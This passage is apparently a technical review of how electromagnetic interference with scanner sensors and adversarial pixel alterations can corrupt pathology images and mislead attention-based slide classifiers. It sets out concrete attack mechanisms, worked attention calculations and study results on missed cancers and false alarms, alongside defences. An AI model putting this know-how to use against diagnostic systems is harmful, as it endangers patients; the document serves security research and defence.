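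Because this mechanism is simple, researchers can simulate it in software. In *A Simulation Framework for Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2024), Zhang, Cheung and colleagues photographed 100 pictures with and without interference, identified the missing rows, and removed the same rows from the clean images. They compared the results using structural similarity, a measure that equals 1 for identical images.

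Before colour reconstruction, the simulated and real attack images had a similarity of about 0.9, as high as that between two clean photographs of the same picture. Removing random rows gave about 0.5. After colour reconstruction, the similarity was 0.80 between the simulated and real images, 0.87 between two clean photographs, and 0.67 for random row removal.

Real and simulated images also reduced the performance of object-detection models by similar amounts. The researchers found no statistically significant difference, although a small comparison can miss a real one. The simulation reproduces the damage once someone knows which rows are missing, but it can't predict how many rows a given signal would remove or where. It also simplifies the processing inside a real camera.

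In *Anti-ESIA*, Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used this kind of simulation to compare how much a classifier is confused by the lost rows themselves and by the resulting strips, which falsify the colour of the remaining image. They removed up to half of the rows from 495 everyday photographs, once with the strips and once without them. The strips caused about 74% of the total loss of accuracy in the image classifier they tested.

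This is a concern for pathology because haematoxylin and eosin staining conveys much of its information through colour. A purple strip might also be harder to notice on purple and pink tissue than on a street scene. Both points are inferences, since the experiment used one classifier, no tissue and no physical interference.

Zhang and colleagues also simulated strips for other models. The accuracy of three image classifiers fell by 16% to 31% relative to clean images. The largest drop, from 0.71 to 0.49, was in ResNet50, the network that Lu and colleagues used to turn tiles into feature vectors. The test used images of everyday objects and measured the network's final answers, so it doesn't show how much a tissue tile's feature vector would change. But it suggests that a commonly used extractor isn't naturally immune to this kind of damage.

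### Rainbow bands without lost data

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) reported in *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* that, under particular conditions, interference can add semi-transparent red, green and blue bands to a CMOS image without making the camera lose any data. Until then, it was reasonable to think that interference could damage these images only by making the camera lose rows.

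Checksums and digital signatures can't reveal interference that acts before the camera turns the signal into numbers. The researchers think the interference probably acts on the pixels directly, but they haven't established the mechanism.

They photographed 93 street scenes and ran six object-detection models on the images. Recall, the share of real objects that a model found, fell in all six, from 0.719 to 0.513 in one model but only from 0.742 to 0.735 in another. Precision rose in one model. The effect evidently depends on the model, so testing a single slide classifier wouldn't show how others would respond.

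The rainbow bands are also much cruder than the CCD patterns. Nobody in these studies has injected a chosen picture, such as a cluster of cancer cells, into a CMOS camera. In *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) disturbed all four CMOS sensor models they tested and used pixels shaded from light to detect the interference. *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition* (2026) describes an attack on a modern imaging device with closed hardware, carried out without tuning the signal to that device.

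### What carries over to slide scanners

A slide scanner contains photodiodes, amplifiers, converters and electrical connections, like any other digital camera, so strong enough interference should change its pixel values. It is an open question how strong the interference would have to be and what the image would look like. Except where a study is named, what follows is inferred from how scanners work.

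The lamp should reduce the effect of interference on the scanner, because the camera needs less gain to reach the same brightness when more light hits the sensor. In the earlier example, a signal of 60 with a gain of 2 gave 120, and an injected 15 added 30 levels. With twice the light, the scanner could reach 120 with a gain of 1, and the same interference would add only 15. This fits the barcode test, in which Köhler and colleagues found that longer exposures weakened the attack.

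Interference could brighten dark, stained nuclei more than bare glass, which is already almost white in a scan. This would reduce the contrast between the nuclei and the surrounding tissue, and a classifier might depend on that contrast. With a CCD sensor, interference might also darken the glass or the pale tissue between the nuclei.

Scanners that photograph a slide one field at a time make an attack harder. Ignoring overlap, a sensor that captures 2,000 × 2,000 pixels at a time needs 2,500 exposures to cover a slide image of 100,000 × 100,000 pixels. Interference during one exposure would damage about 60 tiles, or 0.04% of the image. To hide a small tumour this way, the attacker would have to know which exposure contained it.

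Interference that lasted the whole scan could affect every field. If the signal kept the same timing relative to the exposures, the same stripes would appear in each field and form a regular grid across the slide. Otherwise, the stripes would drift from one field to the next, as Köhler and colleagues observed between video frames when their signal didn't match the camera's readout rate.

Line scanners would produce different patterns, because they read a narrow row of pixels repeatedly while the slide moves past. Interference that affected the same part of every row would leave bands along the direction of travel, similar to the faint bands that line scanners sometimes produce without interference. Interference that changed from one row to the next would leave bands perpendicular to the direction of travel.

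The coloured strips may not appear in images from line scanners. The strips depend on a mosaic of filters, whereas a line sensor can have a separate row of photodiodes for each colour. Losing a row from such a sensor would remove a thin slice of tissue, or shift one colour relative to the others and leave coloured edges. An area scanner with a Bayer pattern would be closer to the cameras in the experiments if its electronics also discard bad rows and close the gap. A scanner that requested the missing row again, or stopped with an error, wouldn't show the strips.

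Stitching could either reduce the damage or make it worse. Where two fields overlap, software that averages them would halve an error present in only one. But the software also aligns the fields by comparing the overlap, so a strong false pattern there could make it misalign them. Interference while the scanner is focusing might also blur a field, even if the interference stops before the exposure.

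Shrinking the image afterwards also reduces some kinds of damage. Many pipelines read tiles at half the resolution of a 40× scan, so each pixel is an average of four. This averaging halves random noise that differs from pixel to pixel but hardly affects a band dozens of pixels wide.

Shielding probably offers more protection than any of this. Ren and colleagues placed various materials around their cameras and found that metal plates worked best, though no material blocked the interference completely. A slide scanner should be easier to shield than a surveillance camera, which needs an opening towards the scene, because the scanner's whole light path can lie inside its cabinet. The cabinet would still have openings for doors, ventilation and cables.

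Passing the usual electromagnetic compatibility tests offers limited reassurance, because those tests mainly concern accidental interference. Jiang and colleagues note that manufacturers balance protection against cost, size and performance, and that attackers look for the parts left exposed.

Zhang and colleagues tested cables between 16 centimetres and one metre long and disturbed the image with every one, so using a short cable isn't enough to prevent interference. The effect was weakest with the longest cable but didn't follow a simple trend with length. Optical fibre would protect the connection between the camera and the computer because it carries light instead of electric current, but the circuits inside the camera would still be electrical.

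Distance is a stronger limit. In the same tests, the coloured strips had disappeared at 20 centimetres, and the longest range in GhostShot was one metre. More powerful equipment might extend the range, but Jiang and colleagues note that researchers have rarely verified this. On present evidence, an attacker would need a device very close to the scanner or inside it.

Precise timing is harder still, and the same review found it in relatively few attacks. It would be needed to place a convincing patch of cancer on one part of a slide, but not merely to disrupt the image. The stripes in GhostShot suggest that disruption can be enough to hide a tumour from a classifier in a single tile. The simplest way to reach every tile that contains cancer would be to keep the interference on for the whole scan, but that would also put stripes on the healthy tissue, and on the next patient's slide if nobody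 switched it off in time, giving the laboratory more chances to notice.

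## How corrupted tiles change the result for the whole slide

The GhostShot experiment tested individual tiles, so it did not show whether damage to some tiles changes the prediction for a whole slide. That depends on how each step of the software handles the damage. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers removed tiles from good scans, or added tiles to them, and checked how the prediction changed. These experiments show precisely how a given change affects the prediction, but not how often a faulty sensor would cause that change.

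### Missing tissue and unwanted glass

Lu and colleagues' program first detects tissue by keeping regions whose colour saturation is above a threshold. Interference that faded pale tissue could therefore make the program discard it, and a false tint could make it keep bare glass as tissue. In both cases the program would continue without an error message.

Ordinary scans already cause such mistakes. In *The impact of tissue detection on diagnostic artificial intelligence algorithms*, Boman, Mulliqi and colleagues (2025) ran an attention-based model for grading prostate cancer twice, once with a conventional threshold to find the tissue and once with a trained network. Out of 27,272 slides, only the threshold failed to find any tissue in 116, only the network failed in 2, and both failed in 22. Where both found tissue, overall grading accuracy was about the same, but the predicted grade changed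 in 120 of 3,459 cancerous slides (3.5%). The researchers thought these errors would probably go unnoticed unless the software flagged them or let a pathologist easily see which tissue it had used.

How much this matters depends on the tissue. Tommasino and Rinaldi (2026) tested CLAM's default tissue detector in *SCOUT*. On slides with a variety of stains, it missed an average of 47% of the tissue area, but on lymph nodes stained with haematoxylin and eosin, it excluded only 3.1% of the tumour area that pathologists had outlined. They concluded that any good tissue mask leads to a similar classifier for such slides. A lymph-node classifier can therefore tolerate some error in the tissue mask as long as the tissue stands out from the glass, but a sensor fault that lowered the contrast would remove that tolerance.

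Many programs also discard small pieces of the mask. In *BagShift*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried an extreme version that kept only the largest connected piece of tissue. Their lymph-node classifier then had an AUROC of 0.920, compared with 0.976 when they removed the same number of tiles at random. Keeping the two largest pieces removed the disadvantage. A bright stripe could make such a rule more dangerous by splitting one piece of tissue into two on the mask. The program would then discard the smaller part, even though the stripe had damaged only a narrow band.

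### How colour correction spreads a local fault

Some pipelines next apply colour normalisation, which adjusts an image's colours to match a reference image and so reduces differences between laboratories. The simplest methods calculate the adjustment from the whole tile. Suppose interference adds 40 brightness levels to half of a tile's pixels. The tile's average rises by 20, so a method that matches averages subtracts 20 from every pixel. This leaves the damaged half 20 levels too bright and makes the undamaged half 20 levels too dark.

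Jabar, Torkpour and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Color Normalization Methods in Histopathology*, measured this effect for 11 methods, using tiles with folds or blurred areas. They normalised each tile twice, once unchanged and once with the defect painted near-white, then compared the colour of the nuclei outside the defect. Reinhard and histogram matching, the two methods that rely on whole-tile statistics, were among the most sensitive, shifting the colour of these nuclei by about 11 units or more on a standard scale of colour difference. Elsewhere in the study, differences above 5 were counted as visible. Three trained networks, StainNet, Pix2Pix and StainGAN, were the least sensitive, with shifts of up to 6.6 units. White paint also affects a tile's statistics, so these figures compare a defect with a white patch rather than with healthy tissue.

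A visible colour change may not affect the software's performance. When Jabar and colleagues trained a separate nucleus-detection network for each normalisation method, all 11 networks performed almost equally well on average. But each network had been trained on its own method's colours, whereas a network would not have been trained on the colours produced by an unexpected fault.

Normalising each tile separately keeps any error inside that tile. *Physical Color Calibration of Digital Pathology Scanners* (2023) describes a version that estimates the stain colours once, from 100 randomly chosen patches, and applies the result to the whole slide. If a fault affects a tenth of the tissue, about ten of those patches will contain it, and a weaker form of the error will reach every tile.

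That method also converts brightness I to optical density, a measure of how much light the stain absorbs:

OD = −log₁₀(I / 255)

Because optical density is logarithmic, the same added brightness lowers it more in dark areas. If interference adds 30 levels to a dark nucleus with a brightness of 60, its optical density falls by 0.18. Adding 30 levels to pale tissue at 200 lowers it by only 0.06. The nuclei, which carry much of the evidence for cancer, therefore appear to lose the most stain.

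Some pipelines skip normalisation. Boman and colleagues note that the developers of the foundation models UNI and Virchow trained them without it, to expose them to more variety.

### From features to a slide score

The extractor now turns each tile into a feature vector h_k, and attention pooling combines the vectors. In many models the last step is linear: the predictor multiplies the combined vector by learned weights u and adds a constant c. Because the attention weights a_k sum to 1, the slide's score is simply a weighted average of one number per tile:

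slide logit = Σ_k a_k v_k, where v_k = uᵀh_k + c

The tile's value v_k is the score the slide would get if that tile were the only one. A logit is a score that can take any value, and the model converts it to a probability with 1 / (1 + exp(−logit)). A logit of 0 therefore gives a probability of 0.5, the threshold used below.

A fault in a tile can affect the slide's result by changing the tile's value, its attention score, or both. The tile's feature vector can change a lot without changing either, in which case the prediction stays the same.

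Take an invented slide with 1,000 tiles, of which 20 show tumour. Each tumour tile has an attention score of 4 and a value of +4. Each normal tile has an attention score of 0 and a value of −2. Since exp(4) is about 54.6, the tumour tiles together count for 20 × 54.6 = 1,092 and the normal tiles for 980. The tumour's share of the attention is 1,092 / 2,072, or 53%, and

slide logit = 0.527 × 4 + 0.473 × (−2) ≈ 1.16

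This gives a probability of 0.76, so the model correctly classifies the slide as cancerous.

If a fault makes 10 of the tumour tiles look normal, the tumour's share falls to 36%, the logit to 0.13 and the probability to 0.53. The answer is still correct, but if one more tumour tile looked normal, the logit would fall to −0.01 and the answer would be wrong.

The fault could instead leave the features and attention scores of all 20 tumour tiles unchanged and raise the attention scores of 10 normal tiles from 0 to 6. Since exp(6) is about 403, these 10 tiles take 66% of the attention, and the tumour tiles' share drops to 18%. The logit is then −0.93 and the probability 0.28, so the model misses the cancer.

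A fault can remove evidence only by hitting the tumour, which covers 2% of this slide, but it can capture attention by hitting almost any ten tiles if the model happens to score the damage as important.

The same calculation applies to errors in tissue detection. If 1,000 tiles of bare glass are wrongly included and the model treats them as normal tissue, the slide has 20 tumour tiles among 2,000. That is the same proportion as 10 among 1,000, so the logit is again 0.13.

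### When the evidence is lost

If a fault removed half of all tiles at random, the example slide would keep about 10 tumour tiles and 490 normal ones. Their proportions, and so the score, would stay the same. Yuan and colleagues found a similar result on CAMELYON16, where keeping a random half of each slide's tiles lowered the AUROC only from 0.992 to 0.984.

Their main experiment was much harsher. For each slide, they kept the features and the trained model fixed and changed only which tiles the model received. One selection took 128 tiles from all over the tissue, and the other took 128 neighbouring tiles around a random point. Both took the same amount of computation to process, but the second left most of the slide unseen.

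| Test | All tiles | 128 scattered tiles | 128 neighbouring tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer grade: agreement with the reference grade (100 = perfect) | 94.1 | 92.6 | 76.2 |
| Lymph nodes: AUROC | 0.992 | 0.882 | 0.685 |
| Lymph nodes with small metastases: sensitivity | 64% | 30% | 7% |

Pathologists' tumour outlines, which the researchers had not used in training, explain the lymph-node result. On slides with small metastases, the scattered selection included some tumour 53% of the time and the neighbouring selection only 10% of the time. Most errors underestimated the disease. With neighbouring tiles, the model missed about three-quarters of all cancerous slides but still classified more than 99% of the cancer-free slides correctly. It also tended to grade prostate cancers too low. A fault that only removes evidence should therefore cause missed cancers much more often than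 false alarms.

The effect depends on the task. When the same researchers had a model distinguish two types of lung cancer, restricting it to neighbouring tiles lowered AUROC by less than one percentage point. This is probably because either type can be recognised from many parts of the tumour, but the researchers caution that the datasets also differed in other ways. For example, 128 tiles were a quarter of the maximum for a lung slide but only about 2.5% of a typical lymph-node slide. Few sensor faults would erase 97.5% of a slide, so the lymph-node figures illustrate how the model fails but don't measure the effect of a typical fault.

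A model can also miss a small tumour that is clearly visible. In *Explainable AI for computational pathology identifies model limitations and tissue biomarkers*, Kaczmarzyk, Kim and colleagues (2024) developed HIPPO, a method that adds tiles to a slide or removes them and measures the change in the prediction. They applied it to attention-based models trained on CAMELYON16 with six different feature extractors.

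One test added a single tumour tile, 128 µm wide, to each of 80 cancer-free slides. The model using UNI missed the tile on 33 slides (41%), the one using CTransPath on 28 (35%) and the one using Virchow2 on 24 (30%). The other three models detected it on every slide. The UNI model had classified every slide in the original test set correctly, so that test set did not reveal this weakness. Because all 80 slides received the same tumour tile, the models might rank differently with another tile.

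The researchers then searched for the tumour tiles that influenced each model least. In some cases they could add up to 1.5 square millimetres of tumour, about 90 tiles, without a positive result. Most of these tiles looked much like the ones the models detected easily. A stripe that hides a few especially recognisable tiles could therefore cause a miss even when most of the tumour remains clear.

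### When other tissue misleads the model

Kaczmarzyk and colleagues also found what looks like a natural case of captured attention. The CTransPath model missed a metastasis on one slide, where its attention was mostly on fatty tissue. When they removed the fat, attention moved to the tumour and the model classified the slide correctly.

They then copied the same fat into other cancerous slides that the models had classified correctly. Across five models, the fat turned 11 of 209 correct results into misses, ranging from 1 of 46 for Phikon to 5 of 30 for RetCCL. Irrelevant tissue can therefore make a model miss an intact tumour, although this fat usually did not. An image fault might receive more attention than ordinary fat because the model has never learned to ignore it, or less because it doesn't resemble anything the model gives weight to.

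Tissue around a tumour can lead a model to classify a slide as cancerous even without the tumour itself. After the researchers removed every tumour tile from the cancerous slides, the UNI model still classified 27% of them as cancerous. They also took a ring of tissue about one millimetre wide from around each tumour and added it to cancer-free slides. On average, the rings from 10 of the 49 cancerous slides produced a positive result, though they contained no outlined tumour. A model like this might still give the right answer after a fault had hidden the tumour, but it might also give a false alarm if a fault made healthy tissue resemble the tissue around a tumour.

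Comparing attention maps before and after a fault can mislead, because a model's prediction may not depend on the tiles that get the most attention. Kaczmarzyk and colleagues deliberately trained a model on data in which every cancer-free slide had a blue square. Its attention map highlighted the tumours, yet removing them made no difference to its predictions, because it had learned to treat the absence of the square as a sign of cancer. *GCE-MIL* (Li and Su, 2026) reports a similar mismatch in ordinary models, where removing the tiles with the most attention often barely changed the prediction. A shift of attention toward damaged tiles is therefore a reason to suspect them, but removing those tiles and running the model again is a better test.

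### Faults that repeat across the slide

A fault that occurs in every field of view, such as a fixed set of stripes, changes many tiles in a similar way. To see what averaging does to it, split the change in each tile's value into a part δ that all tiles share and a part r_k that varies independently from tile to tile. If the attention weights stay the same, then

change in slide logit = δ + Σ_k a_k r_k

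The shared part reaches the slide's logit in full because the weights sum to 1. If every value in the example falls by 1.5, the logit also falls by 1.5, from 1.16 to −0.34, and the model misses the cancer. The result would be the same for a slide with 40,000 tiles, because a larger slide needs more fields of view and each one has the same fault.

If the fault lowers the values of only a quarter of the tiles by 6, and affects tumour and normal tissue equally often, the average fall is still 1.5.

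The independent part partly cancels, because some tiles move up while others move down. If r_k has a standard deviation of σ, its contribution to the slide's logit has a standard deviation of

σ × √(Σ_k a_k²)

With equal weights on 1,000 tiles, the noise is about 0.03σ. On the example slide it is 0.12σ, the same as in a plain average of 71 tiles, because 20 tiles hold more than half of the attention. Averaging over thousands of tiles reduces noise less when a model concentrates its attention on a few of them.

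Random noise can also have a shared effect. A grainy image has roughly the right average brightness, but the extractor may respond to the grain itself, which could move the feature vectors of all tiles in a similar direction. Averaging can't remove this shared movement, which is part of δ.

Faults affect attention scores differently from values. If a fault adds the same amount to every tile's score, the softmax cancels it and the attention weights don't change. A general loss of contrast is more harmful. Suppose nuclei fade across the whole slide, so that the tumour tiles' attention score falls from 4 to 2 while normal tiles stay at 0. The tumour's share of attention then drops from 53% to 13%, and the slide's logit falls to −1.21, even if no tile's value changes.

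### Which aggregators should be more robust

Mean pooling and max pooling give very different results on the same slides. Each cell in the table shows the logit, followed by the probability in brackets.

| Slide | Attention | Mean | Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, no fault | 1.16 (0.76) | −1.88 (0.13) | 4.00 (0.98) |
| Cancer, 10 tumour tiles look normal | 0.13 (0.53) | −1.94 (0.13) | 4.00 (0.98) |
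| Cancer, 10 normal tiles capture attention | −0.93 (0.28) | −1.88 (0.13) | 4.00 (0.98) |
| Cancer, every value falls by 1.5 | −0.34 (0.42) | −3.38 (0.03) | 2.50 (0.92) |
| Cancer-free, no fault | −2.00 (0.12) | −2.00 (0.12) | −2.00 (0.12) |
| Cancer-free, 1 tile looks like tumour | −1.69 (0.16) | −1.99 (0.12) | 4.00 (0.98) |

A fault in a few tiles barely changes the result of mean pooling, but mean pooling misses the cancer even on the undamaged slide, because the 20 tumour tiles add only 80 to the total logit while the 980 normal tiles subtract 1,960. A lower threshold could separate this slide from a cancer-free one, but their logits differ by only 0.12, so raising every tile's logit by that amount would give a cancer-free slide the same result. A network trained with mean pooling would probably learn higher logits for tumour tiles, which would widen the gap.

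Max pooling looks very good on the cancerous slide because it has no attention for corrupted tiles to capture and gives the right answer as long as one good tumour tile survives. Its weakness is that a single tile can cause a false alarm. Noise makes this worse because the method always picks the highest-scoring tile. If random noise with a standard deviation of 1 affects the 1,000 tile values on a cancer-free slide, the highest will typically be about 3.2 above the average, which raises the slide's logit to about +1.2 and its probability to nearly 0.8. Attention pooling would need ten false tumour tiles to make the same mistake on this slide.

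A compromise is to average the ten highest values. On the example slide, the average is still +4 after ten tumour tiles are lost, and a single false tile on a cancer-free slide gives an average of only −1.4. However, the model then needs at least four tumour tiles to detect a cancer.

More elaborate aggregators don't solve the problem of missing evidence. Yuan and colleagues repeated the prostate test with CLAM, DSMIL and TransMIL. Restricting these models to neighbouring tiles lowered agreement by 15.6 to 17.1 points, about as much as for plain attention pooling, even though their training had included restricted selections. In the lymph-node test, training on such selections did not consistently improve plain attention pooling. The researchers point out that many of these selections were labelled "cancer" but contained no tumour, so the model had nothing useful to learn from them.

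One could also classify regions of the slide separately and average their predictions, so that a local fault could affect only one prediction. But this performs worse even on good scans. When Yuan and colleagues gave the prostate model five regions per slide, averaging the separate predictions gave 7.9 points less agreement than pooling all the tiles first. With 20 regions, which together covered nearly every tile, averaging was still 8.7 points worse than using the whole slide.

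Limiting how much attention one tile can receive is a more direct response to capture. Ye, Hamidi and colleagues (2026) observed in *ASMIL* that attention often jumps between different parts of the same slide during training, and that softmax tends to concentrate it on too few tiles. Their method keeps a second copy of the attention module, the anchor, whose parameters are a slowly moving average of the main model's. The main model's attention becomes steadier because it learns to match the anchor's.

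The anchor replaces the exponential in the softmax with a sigmoid, σ(e) = 1 / (1 + exp(−e)), which never rises above 1:

a_k = σ(e_k) / Σ_j σ(e_j)

Under softmax, a tile with a score of 6 gets 7.4 times as much attention as a tile with a score of 4. Under the sigmoid formula, it gets only 1.6% more. Suppose a model gives tumour tiles a score of 4 and normal tiles −6, with the same values as before, and a fault raises ten normal tiles to 6. Softmax gives a logit of −0.72, so the model misses the tumour. The sigmoid version gives +1.68, a correct detection, because each corrupted tile now counts for about as much as one tumour tile.

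The cap has a drawback here too, because it can make the model miss cancer on an undamaged slide. With the same scores and a single tumour tile, softmax detects the cancer with a logit of 3.74, while the sigmoid version misses it with a logit of −0.29. Training could reduce this problem by pushing the scores of normal tiles even lower.

ASMIL doesn't offer the full protection of the cap, because the finished model still uses softmax and an unfamiliar fault could still give a few tiles very high scores. Ye and colleagues found that the main model didn't train properly with the sigmoid, so they use it only in the anchor, which they discard after training. In their main tests, which used slides without added faults, ASMIL raised the AUROC on CAMELYON16 from 0.945 for plain attention pooling to 0.985. ASMIL's attention is steadier from one round of training to the next, which makes it plausible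 that it would also be steadier between a good scan and a damaged one, but those tests didn't measure this.

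## What experiments with deliberately altered slides found

No published experiment appears to have measured how a sensor-level corruption, physical or simulated, affects the prediction for a whole slide. Ren and colleagues came closest with GhostShot, where interference with a CCD camera lowered a multiple-instance classifier's accuracy on individual tiles from 66% to 40%. Other researchers have attacked slide classifiers by altering the pixels of images after capture. Their experiments show that certain pixel changes cause wrong answers, but not that an attacker could make those changes inside a scanner.

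### Interference with a camera

Accuracy fell by 26 percentage points in GhostShot, which is too large a drop to be chance. With 200 samples, the sampling error on each accuracy figure is about 3.5 percentage points. The uncertainty is somewhat greater if many of the tiles came from the same slide, because neighbouring tissue looks alike. The F1 score, which combines sensitivity and precision, fell from 0.63 to 0.34.

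The same camera and method reduced accuracy more in fire-detection software. Ren and colleagues tested two fire detectors on two sets of photographs, and accuracy fell from 77–83% to 15–21%. The cancer classifier may have been less vulnerable to the method, or it may just have had less accuracy to lose.

Zhang and colleagues can simulate in software the coloured strips that interference causes in CMOS cameras. Anyone could run a slide-level test without a transmitter by applying this simulation to a public slide collection, but nobody appears to have published such a test.

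### Many tiles or a few important ones

Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues published an early study of attacks that alter image files, *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology* (2022). They trained networks to distinguish three types of kidney cancer and two types of stomach cancer, then tested the networks for each task on 249 patients from a different hospital. For every slide, the software classified 100 random tiles and averaged the results, without attention weights.

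The researchers compared ResNet50 with a vision transformer. ResNet50 is a convolutional network, which finds patterns by sliding small filters across the image. A vision transformer cuts the image into small squares and uses self-attention to relate them to each other. For each tile, the attacker used the network's parameters to compute faint noise that would push the prediction away from the correct answer. The table shows the resulting AUROCs.

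| Attack strength | ResNet50, kidney | Vision transformer, kidney | ResNet50, stomach |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.960 | 0.958 | 0.782 |
| Low | 0.919 | 0.944 | 0.380 |
| Medium | 0.749 | 0.908 | 0.029 |
| High | 0.429 | 0.827 | 0.000 |

An AUROC of 0 means that the model ranked every pair of patients from different classes in the wrong order, so the attacker effectively controlled its output. Noise that only destroyed the information in the image would have lowered the AUROC to about 0.5.

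These changes were tiny. If the researchers used the common pixel scale from 0 to 1, the "high" strength of 0.0015 is about 0.4 of one brightness level on the scale of 0 to 255. An ordinary image file stores only whole levels, so saving the tile would round the noise away. An attacker would have to change the pixel values inside the analysis program after it had loaded the image, which is impossible from the scanner's sensor.

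With larger changes, the transformer lost most of its advantage. On a sample of 450 kidney tiles, the same type of attack at a strength of 0.1 (about 25 brightness levels) changed 61% of the transformer's predictions and 64% of ResNet50's. Sensor interference is closer to this size, since it could brighten parts of the image by 41 to 103 levels in the digital CCD cameras that Ren and colleagues tested.

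Most of the attacks needed full access to the network, but one weaker attack needed only its outputs. At the high setting in the table, it changed 24% of ResNet50's tile predictions and 3% of the transformer's, compared with 50% and 14% for the main attack.

Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues didn't report how few tiles an attacker would have to alter, but averaging the tile probabilities sets a minimum. In a slide with 100 tiles, altering one tile can change the average by at most 0.01. Lowering the slide's probability from 0.80 to 0.50 therefore requires altering at least 30 tiles.

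Attention pooling removes this protection. *Combating Extreme Adversarial Vulnerabilities in WSI Classification* (Yao, 2022) showed this with CLAM on the task of telling two types of lung cancer apart, using 1,001 slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public collection. Yao altered only the tiles that received the most attention, fewer than 20 of the 13,255 on an average slide, and changed their colour values by about 3 levels out of 255. The changes affected at most 0.2% of the pixels and caused what Yao calls "massive classification error".

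In most successful attacks, one or more altered tiles received an extremely high share of the attention. But when Yao made the changes stronger, the attack eventually became less effective because the altered tiles received less attention.

Someone attacking a sensor would have little trouble altering enough tiles. In the earlier example of an area scanner, interference during a single exposure damaged about 60 tiles, three times as many as Yao altered. Choosing the tiles would be harder. Yao could calculate the attention weights because the image already existed, whereas a sensor attacker would have to know which tissue the model would weight most heavily before the scanner photographed it. An earlier scan of the same slide could provide this information, but only to someone who had a copy.

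Both studies found that training on altered tiles helped. For ResNet50 on kidney slides, it raised the AUROC under the strongest attack in the table from 0.429 to 0.932. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues caution that this defence requires precise knowledge of the type of attack.

### A single altered tile

Newer foundation models, known as slide-level models, include a pretrained aggregator as well as a pretrained feature extractor, so a user needs to train only a small classifier on the vector for the whole slide. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2025) attacked three of these models, CHIEF, PRISM and TITAN, in *The Butterfly Effect in Pathology*.

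The researchers randomly picked one tile from each slide, about a quarter of a millimetre wide and, by their estimate, about 0.1% of the slide's tiles. They then altered it to move the slide's vector as far as possible from its original value. This required full access to the extractor and the aggregator but no knowledge of the final classifier or the question it answered. They tried four methods on 300 slides for each of six tasks and repeated each test four times with different random tiles.

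The table gives the accuracy on unaltered slides, followed by the accuracy under whichever method did the most damage.

| Task | CHIEF | PRISM | TITAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer in lymph nodes (CAMELYON16) | 84% → 51% | 95% → 45% | 98% → 42% |
| Type of kidney cancer | 96% → 93% | 90% → 44% | 95% → 79% |
| Type of lung cancer | 93% → 92% | 93% → 55% | 96% → 81% |
| Type of brain tumour (12 classes) | 91% → 86% | 90% → 28% | 96% → 67% |
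| IDH gene mutation in brain tumours | 91% → 90% | 89% → 52% | 92% → 83% |
| Oestrogen receptors in breast cancer | 88% → 87% | 83% → 57% | 86% → 80% |

According to the paper's abstract, accuracy fell by up to 20%, but the detailed results include drops of up to 62 percentage points. The size of the alterations is also uncertain. The stated limit was 4 brightness levels out of 255, but one of the four methods has lymph-node and kidney results identical to those listed in the appendix for a limit of 16. With the limit at 4, that method still lowered TITAN's accuracy on lymph nodes from 98% to 51%, so the main finding doesn't depend on whether the limit was 4 or 16.

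Under softmax, one tile receives half of the attention if its score is 6.9 points above those of 1,000 other tiles, and with 7,000 other tiles it needs only 2 points more. The three models may not have failed this way, however, since Liu and colleagues didn't separate the effect on the extractor from the effect on the aggregator.

On lymph node slides, most of the errors were probably false alarms. Cancer-free slides were easier to attack than slides with cancer, which fits the rule that one positive tile makes a slide positive. When the researchers altered eight tiles per slide, the accuracy of all three models fell to between 36% and 43%. About 40% of the slides contain cancer, so labeling every slide cancerous would give about the same accuracy.

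The opposite happened when Yuan and colleagues hid most of each slide: their model missed cancers but rarely raised false alarms. An attacker who can add a misleading tile may find it easier to make a healthy slide look cancerous than to hide a tumour. A sensor attacker who can only cover tissue with stripes could cause either missed cancers or false alarms, depending on how the extractor represents the stripes.

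Altering more tiles usually did more harm than altering one tile more strongly. For TITAN on kidney cancer, increasing the number of altered tiles from one to eight lowered accuracy from 80% to 34%. Raising the limit on changes to a single tile from 4 to 64 levels lowered it only from 82% to 76%. Sensor interference can easily affect many tiles, but Liu and colleagues calculated a separate pattern for each one.

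CHIEF was generally the most robust of the three models and is by far the smallest, with about 29 million parameters compared with 465 million for TITAN and 1.2 billion for PRISM. The researchers suspect that larger models are more sensitive to small changes, but three models are too few to establish this, particularly as they also differ in their training and extractors. Contrary to this pattern, TITAN lost more accuracy on lymph nodes than the larger PRISM.

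The attack was also easy to disrupt. When the researchers added random noise of at most one brightness level to every tile, accuracy returned almost to normal. The attack had cut TITAN's accuracy on lymph nodes from 98.3% to 42.8%, and the noise restored it to 98.5%. A camera's own noise is often at least that large, so the attack pattern would probably not survive capture by a sensor. An attacker who expected the noise could try to design a pattern that withstands it, but these tests didn't include such a pattern.

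### One pattern for every image

The sturdier pattern came from Wang and colleagues in June 2026. They designed one fixed noise pattern that could be added to any tile, instead of calculating a change for each one. They used 900 sample images and a single foundation model, UNI2-h, and limited the change to 20 brightness levels. Their goal was to make the altered tile's feature vector as different as possible from the original's, not to produce a particular wrong answer.

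The test used 7,180 tiles from 50 patients with colorectal cancer. Each foundation model had a simple classifier, trained on unaltered tiles to recognise nine kinds of tissue.

| Foundation model | Accuracy on unaltered tiles | Accuracy with the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| UNI2-h | 97.37% | 12.27% |
| Virchow2 | 97.23% | 25.52% |
| Prov-GigaPath | 96.42% | 48.69% |

Random guessing among nine equally likely tissue types would give 11%, so UNI2-h retained almost no useful information. The other two models also did badly, although the researchers had not used them to design the pattern. The pattern affected more than transformers. On images of lung and colon tissue, it lowered the accuracy of KimiaNet, a convolutional network for pathology, from 92.75% to 46.89%.

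UNI2-h, Virchow2 and Prov-GigaPath are all vision transformers, which Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues recommended for large-scale use in 2022 because they were much more robust. The three models' failure is compatible with the 2022 results because the new pattern was about 50 times stronger than the "high" setting in those tests. The older transformer also failed at a strength similar to the new pattern's.

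Wang and colleagues also measured how much it helps an attacker to know the image in advance. When they designed a separate pattern for each image, UNI2-h misclassified all of the images, but the same patterns hardly affected other images, on which accuracy was still 95%. A pattern designed for one tissue type reduced accuracy to 29.8% on new images of that type, while the universal pattern reduced it to 12.27% on new images of all types. An attacker who can reproduce the universal pattern precisely therefore has little need to know the patient's tissue type.

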